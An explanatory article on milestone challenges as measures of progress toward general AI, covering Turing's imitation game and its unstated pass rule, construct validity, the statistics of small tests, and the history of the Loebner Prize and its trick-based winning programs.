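# Milestone challenges as measures of progress toward general AI: Turing-style tests, games, competitions and expert panels

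## What a milestone challenge is and what it is supposed to measure

A milestone challenge is a specific feat proposed as a sign of how near machines are to general intelligence. The best known is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. In others, a machine must beat the world chess champion, win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, or satisfy a panel of experts. Researchers use these challenges to direct their work, and forecasters estimate when machines will meet them.

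The feats stand in for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The field has not agreed on an exact definition, including whether the system must match an average adult or the best specialist in each subject, and how often it may fail. Two people can therefore agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, which is one reason claims to have reached AGI, such as those of September 2026, are hard to settle.

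A feat avoids much of this argument because people can watch it happen. Turing wanted to avoid arguing over the word "think". Feats also help with a more ordinary difficulty. *Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence*, a 1996 paper, notes that it is hard to tell whether a given piece of research brings the ultimate goal any closer. According to the paper, a good challenge problem focuses research and yields concrete lessons. Its example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. The lesson was definite, though many researchers disliked it: Deep Blue got its strength from brute-force search through enormous numbers of positions. When Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, everyone could see that it had won, but it could do nothing except play chess.

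### Task, protocol, judge and pass rule

Anyone who sets a milestone must specify a task, a protocol, a judge and a pass rule. The task is what the machine has to do. The protocol is the set of conditions it works under: the time, the tools, the topics, the number of attempts and what the machine is shown. The judge is whoever assesses the performance, and the pass rule is the result that counts as success.

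Suppose a newspaper offers a prize for the first program that can "write a recipe as good as a chef's". The only program entered makes five attempts at a recipe for each of ten soups and ten cakes, and its makers submit the best attempt for each dish. A kitchen cooks every submitted recipe alongside a chef's version of the same dish, and ordinary diners choose the one they prefer without knowing which is which. The program wins if diners prefer its version in more than half of the 20 pairings. They prefer nine of its soups and two of its cakes, 11 in all, so it wins. The table shows what would have happened if the newspaper had changed one part of the test and left the other three alone.

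| Part changed | New choice | Program's wins | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As above | 11 of 20 | Pass |
| Task | Cakes only | 2 of 10 | Fail |
| Protocol | First attempts only | 7 of 20 | Fail |
| Judge | Professional cooks | 4 of 20 | Fail |
| Pass rule | At least three quarters of pairings | 11 of 20 | Fail |

The program is the same in all five rows, and the newspaper's one-line announcement fits each of them. The pass is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a program whose recipes win only 40% of such pairings in the long run would still win 11 or more out of 20 about one time in eight. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber makes the general point about Turing's test in *Does the Turing Test demonstrate intelligence or not?* (2006). He sets out the step from passing to intelligence as an argument with premises, and notes that a single pass may be luck, so a program must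 be shown to have a lasting ability to pass.

Real milestones have at times left each of these parts unspecified. The New Atlantis, an American journal, complains that Turing did not say how many observers the machine must convince, how well qualified they should be, or for how long and on how many occasions it must convince them. The choice of judge is a particular problem because, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) observes, the Turing test gives different results with different judges. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) adds, following an older critique by Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, that a pass alone does not show whether the machine is intelligent or the questioner was not clever enough to ask informative questions.

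The protocol has become harder to write now that most machines attempting milestones are large language models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that a language model is a system trained to predict the next word in a sequence. "Large" refers to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The biggest models have billions and possibly trillions. Much of the training text comes from the internet and records people arguing, calculating and recalling facts, so a model that gets better at predicting the text also gets better at modelling the products of that thinking. Such a model can converse, answer examination questions and write programs.

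The model usually works inside a harness, the software that passes it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions, such as running a calculation or searching the web. A protocol that names the model but not the harness is incomplete, because the same model may fail a task when it has to answer at once and pass when the harness lets it check its work and try again.

### From one feat to general ability

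People care about a milestone mainly because they infer something wider from it, and much less because of the recipes or chess positions it involves. They have two ways of defending the inference.

One way to justify a milestone challenge is to argue that its task is so demanding that only a generally intelligent machine could do it. Researchers call such a task AI-complete, by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation for problems so central to their class that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all the others. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* quotes a 1991 definition from the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, which describes an AI-complete problem as one whose solution presupposes human-level machine intelligence. The glossary's examples were seeing and using language as well as a human does. A year later, a standard encyclopedia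 of the field added general problem solving and reasoning from stored knowledge.

Yampolskiy tried in 2012 to turn the slang into mathematics. He imagines a "human oracle", a function that takes any string of text as its question and can return whatever answer any human mind could produce. A problem *C* is then AI-complete if it has two properties:

1. The human oracle can solve *C*.
2. Some algorithm can convert any other problem that the oracle can solve into *C*, in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input).

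The Turing test has the first property by definition, since it requires human-like performance. It has the second because we can easily turn any problem the oracle can solve into a question in the test, with the solution as the expected reply. Chess lacks the second property because a starting position on a standard board holds too little information to encode an arbitrary question.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had been more cautious in *AI-completeness* (2007), calling the notion worthwhile even though no one had proved any problem to be AI-complete. Yampolskiy's proof supplies what was missing only under his own definition. Its conversion works because a Turing test may contain any question. An actual test contains only the questions that a few judges think of in the time they have, and a machine can get through those without being able to answer the rest. Passing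 an actual test therefore does not show that a machine can solve the unlimited problem the proof covers.

Machine translation shows why a milestone challenge needs a clear rule for what counts as passing. Yampolskiy lists translation as a probable AI-complete problem, and language models now translate routinely. Perhaps translation was never AI-complete, or perhaps everyday translation is easier than the full problem, which includes puns, poems and badly drafted contracts. It is hard to tell which, because nobody attached a pass rule to the claim.

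The other defence of the inference is statistical. On this view, a machine might manage the feat by a special method, but machines that can do it tend to be able to do much else. Schools that admit pupils by examination reason this way about children. The philosopher Daniel Dennett reasoned this way about Turing's test in 1998. He held that passing would predict success at other things but that failing would not predict failure at them, and the same is true of most milestones.

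Whether the correlation holds for machines has to be tested, and in one well-documented case it failed. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed an alternative to the Turing test called the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions about what pronouns refer to. In the original example, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. If "feared" is replaced with "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators instead. People use common sense to work this out, and the designers chose sentences for which statistics about word use would not help. Four systems competed on 60 such questions in 2016. According to Scientific American (2017), the winner got 58% right, compared with the 90% that researchers regarded as a pass. A few years later, language models reached about 90% on a standard set of the questions. *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*,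 Cohn's chapter for the OECD, reports that statistical methods were far more successful than the designers had anticipated, and that reviewers of the results asked for more probing tests. The models were still a long way from having the general common sense that the questions were meant to detect.

Comparing results across many tests gives broader evidence. When people's scores on different tests rise and fall together, psychologists infer an underlying ability. Kearns examined the use of this method on language models. Their scores also rise and fall together, but the common factor is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns's own statistical model separates size from ability, and it predicted scores on new tests more accurately than earlier methods based on size. So one can learn about a machine's wider abilities from its results if the correlations have been checked on machines, because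 correlations found in people may not hold for them.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem before AI researchers did, because they also measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is taken to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the idea to tests of language models and divides it into several separate questions. Content validity concerns whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability. Predictive validity concerns whether the result forecasts later performance. Convergent validity concerns whether the result agrees with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity concerns whether it is independent of tests of different abilities.

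The newspaper's recipe prize has low content validity because soups and cakes are a small part of cooking. Its predictive validity is unknown until someone tests the program on another task, such as planning a restaurant's menu.

A test that is valid for people can be invalid for machines. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that pupils take without a calculator. The examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence of how well a model handles large numbers. This hardly matters for pupils, because those who can do the hard reasoning can nearly always do long multiplication too.

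The same researchers, with a team of 29 expert reviewers, examined 445 published tests of language models. About 78% of the articles defined what their test was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Researchers had designed these tests with some care and published them at leading conferences, whereas many milestones began as a remark in an essay or the terms of a bet.

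### Milestones, benchmarks and contests

The tests in that review were benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark produces a number, such as 58%, whereas a contest ranks its entrants and a milestone is either met or not.

These forms easily turn into one another. Researchers made the Winograd questions into a milestone by setting a threshold of 90%. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in a 2016 contest with a million-dollar prize, and people remember the match as a milestone. Prizes also take both forms. Windham, in *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests*, separates awards for the best entry from awards for whoever first meets a stated goal. The British government's 1714 prize for a practical way to find longitude at sea was the second kind. Best-entry contests tend to need more complex and subjective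 judging, according to a US National Academies report.

Each form has its own weakness as evidence about general intelligence. A contest always produces a winner, even when every entrant is bad. A benchmark shows gradual improvement, but developers can raise the score without improving the ability being tested. Sometimes test items leak into the training text, so the model has in effect seen the answers. Sometimes developers tune for the test, which Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) call benchmark hacking. In their mathematical model of a machine-learning contest, entrants divide their work between "creative" effort, which improves a system in general, and "mechanistic" effort, which improves only its fit to the contest task. A milestone also invites mechanistic effort, and it discards most of the information about performance because a near miss and a hopeless failure both count as "no".

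### Standards for a good challenge

Two computer scientists have published lists of criteria that a challenge should meet. Both lists are mainly for challenges meant to advance research, which is a somewhat different purpose from measuring its progress.

In 2005, Paul Cohen set out criteria for a good challenge. He called the Turing test a goal rather than a test, because an attempt earns no partial credit and builders cannot learn from a failure what to repair. He wanted a challenge to have simple success criteria and transparent scoring, automatic and repeatable if possible, and to give specific feedback on what worked. It should also cost little to enter, take place often, and come as a graduated series in which each step is slightly out of reach. His model was robot soccer, whose organisers want to beat the human world champions within fifty years and make the rules a little harder every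 season. He also wanted tasks long enough for a system to make revealing mistakes, a property he called "ample rope".

Shieber's list appeared in 2016 in a special issue of *AI Magazine* on successors to the Turing test. The issue's editors, Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016), in *Beyond the Turing Test*, held that intelligence has many dimensions and that no one test could definitively measure it. Shieber, a long-standing critic of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, was concerned with prizes that induce people to solve a problem. Cohn summarises his five principles:

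- Occasionality. The organisers make an award only when someone has earned it, so there is no automatic winner each year.
- Flexibility. The judges apply the spirit of the rules and not the letter.
- Transparency. The public can inspect the results, and others can replicate them.
- Absoluteness. A winner has to meet a fixed standard. Being the best entrant is not enough.
- Reasonableness. The goal lies beyond the current state of the art, but not impossibly far beyond it.

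An absolute standard separates a milestone from a contest, where a win may show only that the other entrants were worse. Flexibility lets judges refuse a prize to a program that has found a loophole, but it also opens the pass rule to change after the result is in, and people with money on the outcome will object.

Shieber told Science (2015) that a reasonable competition should be qualitatively beyond current AI, but not as far beyond it as space flight was in Leonardo da Vinci's time. In 2016 he thought the full Turing test was still too far off, and concluded that no prize for general AI could meet all five principles in the short term. A goal near enough to be reasonable is often near enough for a specialised method to reach, as happened with the Winograd questions, and passing is then weak evidence of general ability.

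Cohen's way around this was to insist on universal coverage but accept poor performance at first. A program that could play any two-person strategy game, even badly, would interest him more than one that played chess brilliantly. One of his proposed challenges was to produce a five-page report on any subject, from Jane Austen to penny stocks. He expected early entrants to paste together web pages they barely understood, and later ones to do some original writing. Language models now write such reports on request.

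## Turing's imitation game and its missing pass rule

In 2016, Shieber still thought the Turing test too distant a goal for a prize. The test began as a variation on a parlour game. Alan Turing was a British mathematician who had set out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936. In 1949 he argued with colleagues at the University of Manchester about whether such machines could ever think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called that question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and asked instead how well a machine could play an imitation game. He described the task in detail but wrote much less about the protocol and the judge, and he never gave a numerical pass rule.

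### The game and the jury

The game is first played by three people, without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. C types questions to either of them and reads typed replies, so that their voices don't reveal who they are. C must then decide which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make C choose wrongly. If C asks about the length of his hair, he might reply that it is shingled, a short women's cut of the time, with the longest strands about nine inches. The woman tries to help C, and Turing thought she would do best to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that C should ignore the other player, but this hardly helps because the man can type the same thing.

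Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether C will decide wrongly as often as before. C may ask about anything that can be discussed in writing. In Turing's specimen exchange, the hidden player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate in a simple chess position, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764. The reply, 105621, is 100 too low, whereas an immediate correct answer would have revealed a machine.

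Turing is less clear about whom the machine should imitate. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) finds four line-ups in Turing's paper: a man against a woman, a machine against a woman, a machine against a man, and one machine against another. Some readers have concluded that the machine must pass for a woman. In an introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the philosopher Jack Copeland (2004) calls this unlikely, since Turing later gives the woman's part, B, to a man. Today the machine usually plays against a human of either sex, and organisers call the interrogator a judge and the hidden human a confederate.

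Copeland reads the game between the man and the woman as a baseline for scoring the machine, which does well enough if it fools the interrogator as often as the man does. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads Turing the same way in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. This is the closest Turing's paper comes to a pass rule, but Turing gave no figure for how often a man succeeds, so anyone applying the rule must run the human game first.

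Two years later, Turing replaced the lone interrogator with a jury in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC radio discussion that also included the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Each jury has to judge many times, and the hidden party is sometimes a man, because otherwise jurors could answer "machine" every time and always be right. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury, but Turing did not say how large that proportion must be. Jurors can type anything they like. Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, quotes Turing's remark that their questions need not really be questions, any more than those in a law court are.

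The jury seems to meet one hidden party at a time, with no second one for comparison. Turing had described a similar arrangement in a 1948 report, in which a weak chess player tries to tell whether the opponent in another room is a second weak player or a "paper machine", a person who carries out a program's instructions by hand. He added that he had tried something like it himself.

### How a forecast became a pass mark

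The numbers associated with the Turing test come from a forecast later in the 1950 paper. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance" of correctly telling the players apart. The Manchester computer stored about 165,000 digits at the time, so he was expecting machines with about 6,000 times as much storage. He was about right on the hardware. Neumann, Reichenberger and Ziegler (2009) point out in *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet and Virtual Reality* that personal computers with that much memory became common around the end of the century.

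The figure in "fool 30 per cent of the judges" comes from Turing's prediction of how good machines would be by a certain date, not from a rule for passing the test. He predicted that the interrogator would be right at most 70% of the time, which means the machine would fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that Turing fixed the percentage and the time for his prediction, but that both are adjustable in the test itself.

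Turing's remarks on the radio support the same conclusion. He thought it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance in a test with no questions barred. He may have grown more cautious since 1950, but more probably he had two levels of performance in mind, and 30% was the lower one.

Turing may have meant the experiment to be carried out. He wrote that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting for the end of the century and then "doing the experiment described". Gonçalves regards this remark as partly propaganda for research on learning machines. He takes the 30% as a rough way of picturing a time, predicted by Turing in the same paragraph, when people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Even if Turing meant the suggestion literally, the experiment would have tested his forecast without settling how many judges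 a machine must fool to count as thinking.

According to Gonçalves, promoters of practical tests picked up Turing's forecast because it was the most fully specified version of the game. By 2009 Neumann and colleagues were describing the Loebner Prize as a prize for fulfilling the forecast. They gave the record as three of twelve judges fooled, one short of passing 30%. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 33% of the judges at a public contest. An essay published by BBVA OpenMind calls this the first time a machine passed the test, but Proudfoot denies in IEEE Spectrum that it passed. In his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), Dennett called the test a "conversation-stopper" and wrote that the contests had put it to an unintended use, though he doubted that Turing would have minded.

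### Thirty per cent or fifty

Researchers still disagree about how to score the game. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three approaches: some use the figures in Turing's forecast, some require the machine to do better than chance, and some compare it with the man in the original game. Others ask only that judges be unable to tell machine from human. Suppose a machine fools the judge in 35 games out of 100, and men playing against women fooled the same judges in 40 out of 100. Taking the counts at face value, the machine passes by Turing's forecast, in which judges are right no more than 70 percent of the time, but fails the comparison with the men.

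| Pass rule | Wrong verdicts needed in 100 games | Result for 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast | At least 30 | Pass |
| As good as the man | At least 40 | Fail |
| Indistinguishable from a human | About 50 | Fail |
| Better than chance | More than 50 | Fail |
| "Considerable proportion" of a jury | Turing gave no number | Undecided |

In a three-party game, a judge who cannot tell the players apart has to guess and will be wrong half the time, which is where the 50% figure comes from. Judges who are right in 70 games out of 100 do far better than that; someone tossing a coin would match their score about once in 25,000 attempts. If a judge either identifies the machine with certainty or guesses, being right 70% of the time means identifying it in 40% of games and guessing correctly in half of the other 60%. A machine can therefore pass under a 30% rule even if the judge identifies it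 with certainty in two games out of five.

When a machine scores well above 50%, judges have picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human. This may reflect how the human confederate performed.

### What Turing left open

The length of the conversation affects whether a machine passes. Suppose each exchange has a 5% chance of exposing the machine, and the judge guesses if none does. The machine gets through ten exchanges unexposed 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the judge is right in 70% of games, which is the figure in Turing's forecast. Over 50 exchanges, the machine stays unexposed only 8% of the time, and the judge is right in 96% of games. If passing means fooling the judge in 30% of games, the same machine passes in the short conversation and fails badly in the long one. Turing specified five minutes in his forecast but gave no length for the test itself.

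Better questions have the same effect as more time. A judge who knows enough to raise the chance of exposing the machine to 15% per exchange will be right 90% of the time after ten exchanges. Turing asked for an "average" interrogator in 1950, and in 1952 for jurors who were not experts on machines, at a time when hardly anyone had used a computer.

The number of hidden parties changes what a score means. A judge who questions one party at a time can call everybody human, so a score of 50% no longer means that the judge cannot tell the machine from a person. If judges accept 80% of real people as human, a machine that they cannot tell from a person will also score 80%, and one that scores 50% is fairly easy to detect. A one-at-a-time test is therefore hard to interpret unless the organisers also report how the humans scored. A second party usually helps the judge, who can put the same question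 to both and compare the answers.

Comparing the machine with a human confederate helps the interrogator less if the confederate is a poor example of a human. Turing wanted the confederate to assist the interrogator, but he did not specify the person's age, education or native language. Someone who types curt replies in a second language sets a low standard for the machine. The machine can also lower the standard through the character it assumes. Turing let it use tricks, so it can pose as a foreigner to excuse bad grammar and ignorance of local life. This works best when there is no confederate for comparison, or when the confederate has the same weaknesses.

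Finally, judges behave differently when they know that a machine may be present. ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, struck some users as intelligent for long periods, but they were not trying to expose it as a machine. In Turing's three-party game, the interrogator knows that one of the two players is a machine. In his jury version, the jurors know only that they may be talking to one, and their suspicion will depend on how many machines they expect to meet.

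### Thirty judges

Turing did not say how many games a machine must play either, and small numbers leave a great deal to luck. Suppose 30 judges each hold one conversation and the machine fools ten of them. The observed rate *p* is 1/3, and its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/30), or about 0.086. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from about 16% to 50%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 19% to 51%. (A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments.)

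Ten out of 30 is above the 30% line, but the interval runs from well below that line to a rate at which judges do no better than chance. A machine that fools only 25% of judges in the long run would still have about a one in three chance of fooling nine or more out of 30, which is enough to pass a 30% rule. If its makers entered it in four such contests, it would have about a 79% chance of passing at least one. The result is even less reliable if six judges hold five conversations each, because one gullible judge then affects five of the 30 results.

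The 50% rule has a different problem. An experimenter might declare the machine indistinguishable from a human if the result does not differ significantly from 50%. Suppose the judges are right 20 times and wrong ten times. Judges who were only guessing would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten, so the difference is not significant by the usual standard of one in 20. The machine would pass even though the judges were right twice as often as they were wrong.

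The experiment was too small to detect much. With 30 judges, this procedure would fail to distinguish a machine whose true rate was 40% from one at 50% about four times out of five. With fewer judges it would fail more often, so an experimenter who recruits fewer judges has a better chance of announcing a pass. To support a claim of indistinguishability, the experimenter should decide beforehand how small a difference would not matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies inside that margin. For a margin of five percentage points on either side of 50%, this takes about 385 games, even if the judges are wrong in almost exactly half of them.

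### From imitation to intelligence

Even if a machine passed a long test with hundreds of skilled judges, people would still disagree about what it had demonstrated. Turing called success in the game a criterion for thinking, but said on the radio that he did not want to define thinking. Copeland compares this criterion to breathing, since someone who breathes unaided is alive, but a person can be alive without doing so. The philosopher James Moor treats a pass as good evidence of intelligence that later evidence could outweigh. Proudfoot objects that this makes intelligence a hidden property of the machine. Turing had called intelligence an "emotional concept" in 1948, one that depends partly on the observer, and she concludes that the judge's reaction helps determine whether the machine is intelligent. If she is right, the game measures little beyond that reaction. Using the game as a milestone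 requires a view closer to Moor's.

Many critics complain that the game rewards deception, because the machine wins when the judge mistakes it for a human. Its builders may have it dodge questions and make typing errors, and a machine that answers "Are you a machine?" truthfully loses at once. Gonçalves replies that Turing used "imitation" in a technical sense from his theory of computing, in which one machine imitates another by reproducing its behaviour. Turing wanted to know whether a computer could imitate a human mind in this way. In about 1951 he also called it a "gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that it developed as its makers had planned. He expected human-like mistakes to come from learning, without special coaching. Gonçalves infers from this that nobody has ever held a real Turing test.

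That goes rather far, given that in 1952 Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks". Perhaps he meant that the machine could think up tricks but its builders could not install them. But he did not make that distinction, and a judge reading typed replies could not tell who had devised a trick.

Persistent questioning is a more practical defence against tricks. Turing compared the game without player B to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet, and the machine replies that it would not scan. The interrogator tries "a winter's day", then brings up Mr Pickwick and Christmas. Follow-up questions like these would soon expose a machine that could only change the subject, though it might get through five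 minutes with a stranger too polite to press it.

Another objection is that the game tests likeness to humans, which Neumann and colleagues consider its most serious fault. Turing recognised that a man pretending to be a machine would fail immediately because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and that a machine might likewise think in a way very unlike a man's. He called the objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends him by noting, as Dennett did, that he treated only a pass as evidence. This means the objection doesn't undermine the inference from a pass, but it also makes the game a poor gauge of progress, because a machine far better than people at mathematics fails unless it hides its ability well.

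In 1990 Robert French argued that the right questions would unmask any machine that had not lived a human life, however intelligent it was. People tend to agree, for example, that a pen makes a better weapon than a grand piano makes a wheelbarrow, and that "Flugly" would suit a teddy bear, because they rely on associations picked up over many years. "The Turing Test", an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, questions whether people agree as much as French supposed. It also suggests that a machine able to learn could acquire the same associations, which is easier to believe now that language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

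A machine might also pass without thinking. In 1956 McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, imagined a machine that stores a reply for every possible course of a conversation. It would only look up its next reply, and for a test of limited length, the table of replies would be finite. The philosopher Ned Block published a well-known version of the argument in 1981.

The usual answer is that nobody could build such a table. Suppose the interrogator chooses each message from only a billion possibilities. The table needs 10⁹ replies for the first exchange, 10¹⁸ for the second and 10⁸¹ for the ninth, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). Drew McDermott calculated in 2014 that 50 exchanges would take about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries. Newman made a similar point about time in the 1952 discussion, saying that a program that analysed every variation in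 chess would be quick to write but would run for thousands of millions of years. Copeland adds that the imaginary table would refute a definition of thinking, because a definition has to hold in every possible world, but Turing needed his test to work only in the actual one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that this answer is incomplete, because other kinds of mere simulation may be physically possible even if the complete table is not. A simulation with a much smaller store of replies, and a few ways of steering the conversation towards them, only has to handle the questions judges actually ask. In five minutes, inexperienced judges may not ask many questions it cannot handle.

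## The Loebner Prize and other public contests

Programs of this kind competed every year from 1991 to 2019 for the Loebner Prize. Its founder, Hugh Loebner, ran a New Jersey company that made brass rails and illuminated disco floors. He had a doctorate in sociology and hoped that machines would eventually do all human work. In *Why a Loebner Prize*, his reply to critics, Loebner recalls planning his own conversational program and realising that even if it could pass Turing's test, he would have nowhere to prove it.

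Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003) describes the three prizes that were eventually offered. A bronze medal and about $2,000 went each year to the most human-like program entered, however poor it was. A silver medal and $25,000 were reserved for the first program to pass a limited version of the test, and a gold medal and $100,000 for the first to pass the full version. Awarding the gold would also end the contest. Nobody won the silver or the gold. The bronze was therefore a contest in the sense used earlier, while the other two medals were milestones.

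### Boston, 1991

A committee chaired by Dennett spent almost two years planning the first event. The psychologist Robert Epstein, who directed it, writes that none of them knew what they were getting into. They found that Turing's paper did not specify a result they could interpret, and they rejected his pairing of one machine with one human. Epstein explains that a program paired with a dull human has an easier task than one paired with a lively human, so pairing could not rank the entrants fairly. Instead, each judge would talk to every hidden party in turn. The committee also expected any program to fail in an open conversation, so it posted a single topic at each terminal and told judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile".

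Shieber (1994), who was one of the referees, describes the day in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The plan was for ten agents, six programs and four humans. The committee chose ten judges with no special expertise in computer science from people who had answered a newspaper advertisement. Faulty rented equipment then eliminated two of the humans, and the delay cut each conversation to about seven minutes by Shieber's account (Epstein gives 13). Each judge ranked the eight remaining agents from least to most human, then drew a line across the ranking to separate the supposed computers from the supposed people. Only the rankings determined the winner.

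On average, the judges ranked both humans above all six programs. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", ranked highest among the programs and won $1,500. Five of the ten judges classed it as human. Two did the same for a program that discussed romantic problems, and one for a simulated seven-year-old. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. One of them thought no human could know so much about the subject.

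A program had fooled half its judges at the first attempt, well above the 30% Turing had forecast. Weintraub advertised the program as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett threatened to sue. But the scoring form caused some of the errors. The judges knew that at least two agents were human, and after the breakdown exactly two were. Any judge who followed the instructions and put Clay among the computers therefore had to put a program among the humans. Epstein replied that this could have forced only two mistakes, leaving six of the eight unexplained.

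Weintraub's choice of topic explains several of them. Whimsical conversation is more a style of talking than a topic, so an irrelevant reply counted as whimsy. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which the rules also forbade. Shieber considered the choice of topic an elegant loophole and thought Weintraub deserved to win.

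Shieber named the manoeuvre "PARRY's finesse", after a program from the early 1970s that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling its transcripts from those of real patients, because paranoid patients also change the subject and ignore questions. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, mocked the experiment by proposing to simulate a patient who never replies, using a typewriter connected to nothing.

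The topic limits were also hard to apply. The referees agreed that a judge could ask whether there was much crime in Washington but not whether the city was bigger than a breadbasket. They could not decide whether a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo was about Washington or about marmosets. When a judge asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", the referees worried about whether the question was still about Shakespeare, but she answered "His brooding" and moved on.

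### How the winning programs worked

Weintraub's program used much the same methods as ELIZA, then 25 years old. It searched the judge's message for a keyword and printed a stored reply, or it returned the judge's sentence with the pronouns swapped. When a judge mentioned the weather and asked for a joke, it printed a line about the weather, followed by a question about why the judge needed to tell it that. The swapping often went wrong, as when "aren't you" became "aren't i" at the end of a sentence. But replies appeared on the judges' screens letter by letter, and Epstein notes that Weintraub's program was the only entry to imitate human typing well, including slips and corrections. Another entrant's program typed so slowly that a judge had time for only one or two questions.

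The best account of how to build a winner comes from Hutchens (1997), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*. Jason Hutchens won in 1996 with a program called HeX. He gave himself a month to write it, because he thought that if a month's work could beat programs that had taken years, something was wrong with the contest. He began by reading the transcripts of earlier years. The commonest giveaway was a program repeating itself word for word, and long replies seemed more human than short ones. HeX dealt with each sentence from the judge by trying a series of methods until one produced a reply:

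1. Look for keywords and print a stored reply that it has not already used.
2. Check for a common trick, such as a sum or a nonsense word, and print a joke.
3. Generate a sentence at random from statistics about word order, and keep it only if it contains enough keywords.
4. Fit the judge's words into one of hundreds of templates, so that "What is a glooble?" produces "I don't know what a glooble is".
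5. Complain about the judge's grammar.

HeX also changed the subject from time to time, always to one for which it had stored replies. The third method came from another of Hutchens's programs, MegaHAL, which recorded how often each word followed each pair of words and used those frequencies to pick the next word. Language models are also trained to predict the next word, but they use far more than the previous two. Hutchens entered MegaHAL separately, for fun, and expected it to come last.

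Other winners relied more on stored replies. ALICE, by Richard Wallace, won three times between 2000 and 2004. According to Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003), it picked the best match from a very long list of canned answers and kept no record of what the judge had said before. Thomas Whalen won in 1994 with a program designed to answer questions about a single topic. For the 1995 contest, in which judges could raise any subject, he had his program pose as a barely literate night cleaner who read no newspapers, missed prime-time television and was in trouble over a stolen radio. Whalen wrote answers to the questions the story would prompt, and the program did well as long as judges asked them. It answered other questions with "Huh?" or "I don't know".

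Whalen lost to Weintraub that year, and he thought the reason was his refusal to use non sequiturs, which judges tolerated better than an admission of ignorance. This is a serious defect in a prize meant to encourage progress, because a program that understands nothing but changes the subject can outrank one that understands a little and admits ignorance. A builder who wants to win the next bronze medal does better to write more templates than to improve the program's understanding, but those templates will not help with a conversation nobody anticipated.

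### Changing the rules

Loebner insisted that the contest take place every year and that somebody win it. Most other rules changed, partly because different institutions took turns as host.

| Year | Topic | Time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | One per terminal | About 7 minutes per agent | Judges rank six programs and two humans |
| 2000 | Open | About 15 minutes per agent | Judges rank six programs and four humans |
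| 2006 | Open | 27 minutes per pair | One program against one human |
| 2008 | Open | 5 minutes per pair | One program against one human |
| 2011 | Open | 25 minutes per pair | One program against one human |
| 2019 | Open | Four-day public exhibition | Programs only, as visitors knew |

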